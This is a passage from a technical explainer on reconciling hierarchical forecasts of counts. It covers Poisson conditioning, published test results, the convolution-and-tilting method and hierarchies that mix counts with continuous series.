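Whether the shift is an improvement depends on where the forecasts come from. Suppose the direct forecast for Total had been (0.56, 0.38, 0.06), in full agreement with the parts. Every projection would leave the means unchanged, but conditioning would still change the distribution to (0.679, 0.313, 0.008) and lower the mean from 0.5 to 0.33. If the forecasts for Total, A and B were all based on the same sales records, their agreement is not new evidence, and the lower mean is wrong. With normal distributions,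 counting the same evidence twice makes the intervals too narrow but does not change the means.

For Poisson distributions, the standard choice for counts of independent events, the size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let the base forecasts be independent, let the mean for Total be λ, and let the means for A and B sum to μ. Multiplying the two Poisson probabilities of a total of n gives

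probability of n ∝ (λμ)ⁿ / (n!)².

Unless the counts are tiny, the mean of this distribution is close to √(λμ) − ¼, the geometric mean of the two forecasts less a quarter. The means of A and B keep their original ratio, because independent Poisson counts divide a given total in fixed average proportions. Three examples from Zambon and colleagues show how well the approximation works:

| Base means (Total, A, B) | Sum of parts | √(λμ) − ¼ | Reconciled means (Total, A, B) |
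|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.5, 0.8) | 1.3 | 1.15 | (1.11, 0.43, 0.68) |
| (18, 5, 7) | 12 | 14.45 | (14.44, 6.02, 8.43) |
| (6, 0.5, 0.8) | 1.3 | 2.54 | (2.53, 0.97, 1.56) |

When the counts are large, a quarter of a unit hardly matters, and the reconciled total lies between the two forecasts. When both forecasts are near one, that quarter of a unit can push the reconciled total below both.

Conditioning can also raise the variance of count forecasts, which it never does with normal forecasts. In the last row, the variances of A and B rise from 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.81 and 1.13, because the base forecasts add up only 3% of the time and conditioning moves both parts far into their tails. This is arguably an advantage, since a severe disagreement is a reason to be less certain.

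### Tests of conditioning

Corani and colleagues tested conditioning on three sets of monthly series, each summed over two, three, four, six and twelve months. They compared it with the Gaussian version, which is equivalent to MinT, and with the base forecasts. They scored the forecasts with the ranked probability score, which sums the squared differences between the forecast and actual cumulative probabilities at each count. The figures are skill scores, calculated as the reduction in the ranked probability score divided by the average of the two methods' scores, so 0.5 means a score 40% lower.

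| Data | Series | Share with many zeros | Against the normal version | Against the base forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parts sold | 219 | 94% | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Syphilis cases, United States | 53 | 47% | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Hospital patients | 135 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The advantage over the normal version is large where zeros are common and disappears where counts are high enough for a symmetric distribution to fit. On both low-count datasets, cutting off the negative part of the normal forecasts gave worse scores than leaving them unchanged.

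Zambon and colleagues studied rare events in finance. For each of 3,508 trading days, they counted how many of 29 large European companies had an unusually high price for insurance against their default, in total and in each of five sectors. The concordant shift occurred on 96% of the days. The 90% intervals for the total narrowed from 6.9 to 3.3 companies on average, and their coverage fell from 96% to 91%, closer to the target.

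Zambon and colleagues report a skill score of 0.89 for the whole distribution, which probably overstates the gain. Their energy score uses squared distances, so the terms for spread cancel exactly and only the squared error of the mean remains. The skill score is also an average of daily ratios, and each sector has no events on about three-quarters of the days or more, so any shift towards zero looks like a large relative gain. The mean absolute error for the total fell by a more modest amount, from 1.33 to 1.10. They also fitted the forecasting models to the same days that they used for testing.

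No test has yet shown whether conditioning or DFR is better for counts. Zhang and colleagues compared DFR with bottom-up, top-down and past frequencies, but not with conditioning. They argue that a trained mapping can correct errors in the base forecasts, including those from assuming that the series are independent. Conditioning takes the base distribution as given, so it doesn't correct such errors, but it needs no training, which helps when there is little history.

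### Convolution and tilting

A method from 2026 leaves the bottom-level forecasts alone and changes only the sums. Comiskey (2026), in *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series*, argues that reconciliation can spoil forecasts that already suit their series. The method has two steps:

1. Convolution: compute the distribution of A + B from the forecasts for A and B, treated as independent. This is bottom-up forecasting for distributions.
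2. Exponential tilting: multiply the probability of each total n by e^(γn) and rescale, with γ chosen so that the mean equals the mean of the direct forecast for Total.

In the shop example, the first step gives (0.56, 0.38, 0.06). Tilting with e^γ = 1.29 raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.6 and produces (0.487, 0.426, 0.087). Tilting never assigns probability to values that had none before, so the forecast counts remain non-negative integers.

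But the result is not coherent in the sense used here. A and B keep their means of 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.5, while Total now has a mean of 0.6, and no joint distribution on the coherent points can have these means. A forecaster could fix this by multiplying the probability of each pair (A, B) by 1.29 to the power A + B and then normalizing. This gives Total the same distribution and raises the probabilities for A and B to 0.356 and 0.244, but it changes the bottom-level forecasts, which Comiskey set out to avoid.

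The table gives scores relative to a competing method, so numbers below 1 are better. The first two tests compare against conditioning by importance sampling. The third, which forecasts infant deaths as a share of births in Australia, compares against MinT applied to transformed shares.

| Test | Method | Total | Whole hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Poisson counts | Convolution only | 0.970 | 0.990 |
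| | With tilting | 0.963 | 0.994 |
| Weekly syphilis cases, United States | Convolution only | 5.001 | 3.255 |
| | With tilting | 1.040 | 0.992 |
| Infant deaths, Australia | Convolution only | 0.282 | 7.060 |
| | With tilting | 0.284 | 7.060 |

The simulation is a weak test of reconciliation because it adds noise to the parts after computing the total, so the parts do not sum to the total even in the outcomes. In the syphilis test, adding up the state forecasts gave a very poor national forecast, and tilting corrected it by giving it the mean of the direct national forecast. Tilting matched conditioning on the whole hierarchy, which is a good result for so simple a method, though the test covers only 26 weeks.

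The infant-death test shows the drawback of leaving the bottom level unchanged. The national forecast was much better than MinT's, but the score for the whole hierarchy was seven times MinT's, which Comiskey attributes mainly to the unadjusted forecasts for each state and sex.

### Hierarchies that mix counts and continuous series

In many hierarchies only the bottom level consists of small counts. A single product may sell two units a day in one shop while the whole chain sells thousands, and a normal distribution fits the chain's total well. *Probabilistic reconciliation of mixed-type hierarchical time series* (Zambon, Azzimonti and colleagues, 2024) develops methods for this case and tests them on datasets with up to thousands of series.

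Conditioning extends directly to counts. It weights each whole-number draw from the bottom-level forecasts by the normal density of the upper-level forecasts at the draw's sums, but the sampling is difficult. Suppose 100 products each have a Poisson forecast with mean 1, so their sum has mean 100 and standard deviation 10. If the direct forecast for the total has mean 150 and standard deviation 5, only about one draw in 11,000 reaches even 140. Almost all the weight then falls on a handful of draws, which represent the reconciled distribution poorly.

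The software manual *Probabilistic Reconciliation via Conditioning* (2024) lists two methods for mixed hierarchies, Mix-Cond and TD-cond. Mix-Cond is the conditioning just described. TD-cond works from the top down, first reconciling the sums with one another, as normal distributions, and then dividing each draw of the sums among the bottom-level series according to their forecasts. The shop has only one sum, so Total would keep its probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A total of 1 would go to A or B in the ratio 0.24 to 0.14, the probabilities that the bottom-level forecasts give to those two cases. This avoids the sampling problem, but the forecasts for A and B have no influence on Total.

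Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026), in *fable.intermittent*, describe software that forecasts whole distributions for series with many zeros. A companion package can then reconcile those distributions. Damato and colleagues note that stock control depends on the upper tail of demand. Conditioning often shortens that tail when counts are low, so a shop that reconciles forecasts by conditioning may need to check separately that it holds enough stock for its busiest days.
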